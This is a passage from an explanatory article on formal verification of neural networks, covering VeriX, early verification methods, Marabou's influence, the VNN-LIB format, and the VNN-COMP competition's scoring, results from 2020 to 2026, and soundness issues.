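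Min Wu and colleagues call both explanations "optimal" only in the sense that VeriX could not drop any feature from either one. Finding the smallest possible explanation usually takes too much computation for large networks, so VeriX ranks the features by how sensitive the output is to each one and uses the ranking to choose an order for checking them that tends to give small explanations.

They tested VeriX on image recognition and on a network for taxiing aircraft. For a handwritten 2, the explanation contained many of the white pixels that form the digit, as expected, but also parts of the black background. If some background pixels on the left or in the middle turned white, the network might classify the image as a 0 or a 3, and an explanation that highlighted only the digit would miss this. The guarantee depends on ε, however. If ε is so small that no change within it alters the decision,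 every feature is free to vary and the explanation is empty.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), by Min Wu, Xiaofu Li, Haoze Wu and Barrett, introduced VeriX+, a follow-up to VeriX that produces smaller explanations in less time. Both systems use existing verifiers for a new purpose, producing explanations, and VeriX can work with verifiers other than Marabou.

### Independent starts in 2017

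Barrett's group did not seed the whole field, since at least one other early method came from outside it. Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu released *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* in 2016 and presented it at the same 2017 conference as Reluplex. Katz and colleagues discussed its finite-set method as earlier work.

The fourth author is the Min Wu who later joined Barrett, since Wu's home page lists the paper. Wu stayed in Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford for several more years. According to an older university page, *Min Wu*, in October 2019 Wu submitted a thesis on robustness guarantees and began postdoctoral work there on explaining language-processing models. VeriX continues that line of research, and its definition of an explanation closely follows an earlier one for language-processing models. Wu thus brought expertise to Barrett's group from a group with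 a rival starting point.

Ruediger Ehlers published another method in 2017, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Ehlers was the sole author, so the paper shows no collaboration with Barrett, though Ehlers could have known about Reluplex. This method, too, influenced work at Stanford, where Haoze Wu and colleagues used Ehlers's linear approximation of the activation functions when they worked backward through Decima.

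Barrett's group was therefore one of several starting points. The award for Reluplex is compatible with this, since CAV honored the paper's five authors for successfully applying verification to "real-world deep neural networks", not for being the first to verify a network.

### Citations and reuse

By April 2026, the citation index Scopus had counted 1,327 citations of the 2017 Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues. Reluplex is therefore widely known, but the total does not measure how many researchers use its ideas. Some who cite the paper build on the algorithm, while others use it as a baseline to beat or mention it only as background. Sälzer and Lange cited it to correct its proof.

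The author list of *Marabou 2.0* is a more direct sign of who contributed. Wu and colleagues came from six institutions: Stanford, the Hebrew University, the company NRI Secure, Heriot-Watt University, the University of Strathclyde and East China Normal University. But 13 of the 17 authors were at Stanford or the Hebrew University, including the one from NRI Secure, who was also affiliated with Stanford. One of the other four, Min Zhang of East China Normal University, had already worked with Barrett and Katz on proof production.

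Former members of Barrett's group have also worked on neural network verification at other universities without making it their main field. Yoni Zohar was a postdoctoral researcher with Barrett and is now on the faculty at Bar-Ilan University. Most of his papers with Barrett are on SMT, but in 2023 the two joined Katz and his student Omri Isac on a theoretical paper about neural network verification.

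Vehicle and CAISAR let users state a property in a more convenient language, then send it to an existing verifier such as Marabou. Vehicle is only partly independent of Marabou, because its developers include Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, the other three outside authors of *Marabou 2.0*. CAISAR comes from the French research institute CEA List, which has no authors on that paper. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues built CAISAR to handle properties that most verifiers can't express directly, such as two networks always giving nearly the same output (*The CAISAR Platform*, 2025). CAISAR combines both networks and the comparison into one larger network, which an ordinary verifier can check.

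Alberti and colleagues connected CAISAR to nine verification tools, including Marabou, and report that companies have used CAISAR on their own problems. This is modest evidence of Marabou's adoption by a separate group, since CAISAR users can just as easily choose one of the other tools.

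## Shared benchmarks and the VNN-COMP competition

Comparing verifiers requires common test problems and a common file format, and Barrett had helped create both for SMT solvers. In 2005 Barrett, Leonardo de Moura and Aaron Stump started SMT-COMP, a yearly contest in which SMT solvers run on the same problems. They hoped it would persuade developers to adopt SMT-LIB, a standard language for writing such problems. Barrett later became a co-author of the standard and wrote version 2.7 (2025) with Pascal Fontaine and Cesare Tinelli.

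Neural network verification has had its own contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020, and since the second edition it has used a standard format called VNN-LIB. The format descends directly from Barrett's field, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), VNN-LIB 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB. VNN-COMP's resemblance to the SMT contest, SMT-COMP, is weaker evidence of influence, because several branches of automated reasoning hold similar competitions.

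### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

A VNN-LIB file describes the allowed inputs and the bad outputs, while the network comes in a separate file. For the two-node network with x between −1 and 1, the property that the output stays below 1.5 looks like this in version 1.0:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

The last line describes a violation, so UNSAT means that the property holds. Any SMT solver can read these five lines, but it also needs the network's equations to answer the query.

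The competition's organizers cite a paper by Stefano Demarchi, Dario Guidotti, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella for the VNN-LIB format. Pulina and Tacchella were verifying very small networks with an SMT solver in 2010, so the format came from a group that started working on neural network verification before Barrett's did.

Version 1.0 was easy to read but could express little. It had no official grammar, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. It also couldn't compare an output with a linear function of the inputs. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak needed such a comparison for a benchmark about taxiing aircraft, so they added connections to the network that copied its inputs into its outputs. A benchmark on power grids had sines and cosines built into its network because the format had no way to write them.

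VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, allows nonlinear operations, and lets one property refer to several networks or to several runs of the same network. Katz and colleagues needed two copies of a network in one query for global robustness in 2017, and Amir and colleagues needed twelve for the circling robot. Users can now state such properties directly. Every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 contest came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and the organizers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

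Ann Roy, Allen Antony, Andrea Gimelli and Matthew Daggitt wrote the paper on version 2.0 (May 2026). Only Daggitt also co-wrote *Marabou 2.0*. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2025 paper for the weaknesses of version 1.0. Five of its eleven authors had worked on Marabou: Daggitt, Omri Isac, Guy Katz, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Haoze Wu. Barrett co-wrote neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 one.

### Who runs the contest

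Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University organized the first VNN-COMP. Barrett competed on the Marabou team with Haoze Wu and Katz, and he did not co-author any of the competition's yearly reports from 2021 to 2026.

Two of the organizers have ties to Barrett. Changliu Liu was the first author of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey that Barrett and Kochenderfer co-wrote. It groups verification methods by whether they use reachability analysis, optimization or search. It also includes simple implementations of the methods and compares them on shared problems, as VNN-COMP does every year on a larger scale. Haoze Wu, Barrett's former student, has been an author of the VNN-COMP reports since 2024 and was also on the Marabou team that year.

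The 2026 VNN-COMP report has nine authors, six of whom also belonged to teams that entered tools. Such double roles are common in this small field. The organizers publish all results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the rankings.

### Rules and scoring

The organizers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses either a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU) or an equally priced one with fewer cores and a GPU. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark should add up to at most six hours. Since 2023, tools have earned no bonus for speed.

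A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for "unknown" or a timeout. The organizers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, and a tool with negative points scores 0. If the best tool answers all 180 queries of a benchmark correctly, it has 1,800 points and a score of 100. A second tool with 170 correct answers and one wrong one has 1,700 − 150 = 1,550 points and a score of 86.1. Without the wrong answer, it would have scored 94.4.

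Nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run that input through the network. If the violation is real, every tool that reported the property as proven loses 150 points.

Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. Because of the scaling, each benchmark in a track has the same weight. In 2026, a set of 12 queries about control systems counted as much as safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about classifying sentences.

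### Results from 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP did not rank the tools in 2020. Twelve teams took part in 2021 and eleven in 2022. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2021 and has won every year since.

| Year | Teams | First | Second | Third | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT | second |
| 2024 (corrected) | 8 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | fourth |
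| 2025 | 8, one withdrew | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | not ranked |
| 2026 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | not entered |

Marabou's best result in these years came in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) ranked it first among the tools that ran without a GPU and ahead of NeuralSAT, which had one.

A year later, Marabou initially placed third, with 751.0 points out of a possible 1,200. However, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scoring program had penalized NeuralSAT and CORA, a tool from Munich, for correct answers in a slightly wrong format. After the correction, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second, and Marabou fell to fourth. Marabou also had 402 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, where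 it scored 0 despite 675 correct answers. Those penalties didn't affect its place, because without them it would have had about 814 points, still well behind PyRAT's 1,000.8.

Marabou's weakness was proving properties of large networks. On two benchmarks with large image classifiers, it found 73 violations, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN's 75, but it proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 248.

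*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. Marabou is not among them, so there is no recent result comparing it with the current leaders.

The 2026 regular track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four of 13 tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth.

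| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP queries correctly, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to 0. Without them, it would have gained about 89 points and finished third, one point ahead of PyRAT.

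### The leading tools and their origins

α,β-CROWN grew out of CROWN, a method for bound propagation that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. The lower of CROWN's two lines around an undecided ReLU can vary, because αb lies on or below ReLU(b) for every slope α between 0 and 1. In the two-node network this gives

f(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

With slopes 1 and 0, the bound is x, which can be as low as −1, while equal slopes give a bound of 0, the true minimum. A later version, α-CROWN, starts with some slopes and improves them step by step.

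Another extension, β-CROWN, adds case splits to the calculation. In the branch where x ≥ 0, subtracting βx from the output cannot raise it as long as β is not negative, so a lower bound on f(x) − βx is also a lower bound on f(x). The bad slopes from before gave f(x) ≥ x. With β = 1, the bound becomes x − x = 0, so the split raises it from −1 to 0 without a linear program. The computation uses only multiplications and additions, which a GPU can carry out for many branches at once.

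None of this came from Barrett's group, which borrowed Marabou's default bounds from the same line of work. The one indirect connection is a 2018 paper by Rudy Bunel and colleagues, which the α,β-CROWN team cites for branch and bound. The paper presented a general framework that covered Reluplex as a special case.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including slopes optimized as in α-CROWN, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". It had no penalties in the regular track and solved only 56 fewer queries than the winner. A high place in VNN-COMP used to suggest years of work on a verifier, but a small team with an AI agent can now build a high-ranking one from published ideas.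 The ranking is therefore a poorer guide than it was to who contributed those ideas.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is closest to Barrett's tradition. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen built it on DPLL(T), the standard design of SMT solvers. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false choice, searches through combinations of these choices, and checks whether each combination is possible in the network. When one isn't, NeuralSAT learns a conflict clause that rules it out. In 2023 Duong and Nguyen named Z3 and the CVC solvers that Barrett helped build as examples of the design. Because NeuralSAT checks combinations with bounds computed on a GPU instead of Reluplex's version of simplex, its results show that an SMT design can still compete, but not that Reluplex's own algorithm can.

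### ACAS Xu and other inherited benchmarks

VNN-COMP still uses test problems from Barrett's circle, though Marabou is no longer in the rankings. The ACAS Xu networks form one of the 24 regular benchmarks. It applies the first four properties from 2017 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, proving 139 and finding violations in 47.

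Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1. The first 45 queries in the 2026 results are apparently the same property on all 45 networks, and PyRAT took less than three seconds for each. Newer hardware accounts for part of the speedup. Three tools have perfect scores on the benchmark, so it can no longer distinguish between the leaders, although SuperSimple solved only half of it.

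Two new benchmarks in the extended track, "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu, also use the name and exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of them, but their names suggest properties that compare two networks or two runs of one network. On the isomorphic set, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, proving 46 properties and finding four violations, while the next best tool solved 40. The monotonic set was much easier. All 50 properties were false, and four tools found every violation.

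The Marabou team contributed another regular benchmark, in which one network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit and the verifier has to show that another network still classifies the digit correctly. Six tools solved all 72 of its queries in 2026. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks, using a construction inspired by the one in Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof. Manino knows which puzzles have a solution, so the right answer to each of the 100 queries is known in advance.

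### Limits of the rankings

Teams see the benchmarks before they submit their tools, so they can tune the tools to them. The developers of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt, say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A user with a new network doesn't have an expert to choose the settings, so a tool may perform worse for that user than it did in the competition. The organizers have listed reducing this tuning as a goal for several years.

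Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular ones, one of them with outside collaborators. α,β-CROWN won, but its team's benchmarks don't seem to have given it an advantage, since it got the full 100 points on each of the other 17 and lost points only on three of the team's own.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple to find out how many of the queries are easy. It looks for a violation by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if that fails. It never splits cases. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries, or 46%, and most of these were violations. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate methods therefore lead mainly because they prove more properties, and a benchmark full of violations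 is a poor test of them.

A single ranking can also hide differences between tools. Matthias König and colleagues at Leiden University (2024) tested verifiers on 79 networks as an ordinary user would run them, without the developers' tuning. They found that no verifier was best on all problems and that the leading ones complemented each other, so running several can solve more problems than running the best one alone. Their study covered only local robustness and predates the 2026 tools. In the 2026 contest, by contrast, α,β-CROWN scored highest on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

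### Wrong answers and proofs

Deciding which answers are right is a more basic problem. In 2025 the organizers found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, one counting only exact violations and one allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. NNV and nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook, were in opposite order in the two rankings.

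Allowing an error can make a true property look false. The output of the two-node network is never more than 1, so it always stays below 1.00005. But at x = 1 the output is only 0.00005 below the limit, and a tolerant check would accept this input as a violation. A verifier that had correctly proved the property could then lose 150 points.

The 2026 rules prevent this. The input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organizers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the limit by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. In the example, both answers would earn full points even though they contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

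False proofs are harder to detect, because they are exposed only if somebody finds a violation. The α,β-CROWN team therefore designed SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden violations that the usual search methods tend to miss. In 2026 it led to eight penalties for NeuralSAT and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN itself, which lost 17 points as a result.

Other benchmarks lack such a safeguard. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network. α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries with known violations, and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. In 2023 they had found that Marabou could report proofs on these same networks where violations were expected. ACT's result may reflect a real advance or a similar fault, and the contest provides no way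 to determine which. Either way, the result reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5.

A proof that a separate program can check would settle such cases. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both list requiring such a proof for every UNSAT answer as a long-term goal. They cite research that makes this conceivable, including the 2022 work of Isac, Barrett and colleagues on Marabou's certificates and newer work by NeuralSAT's developers.
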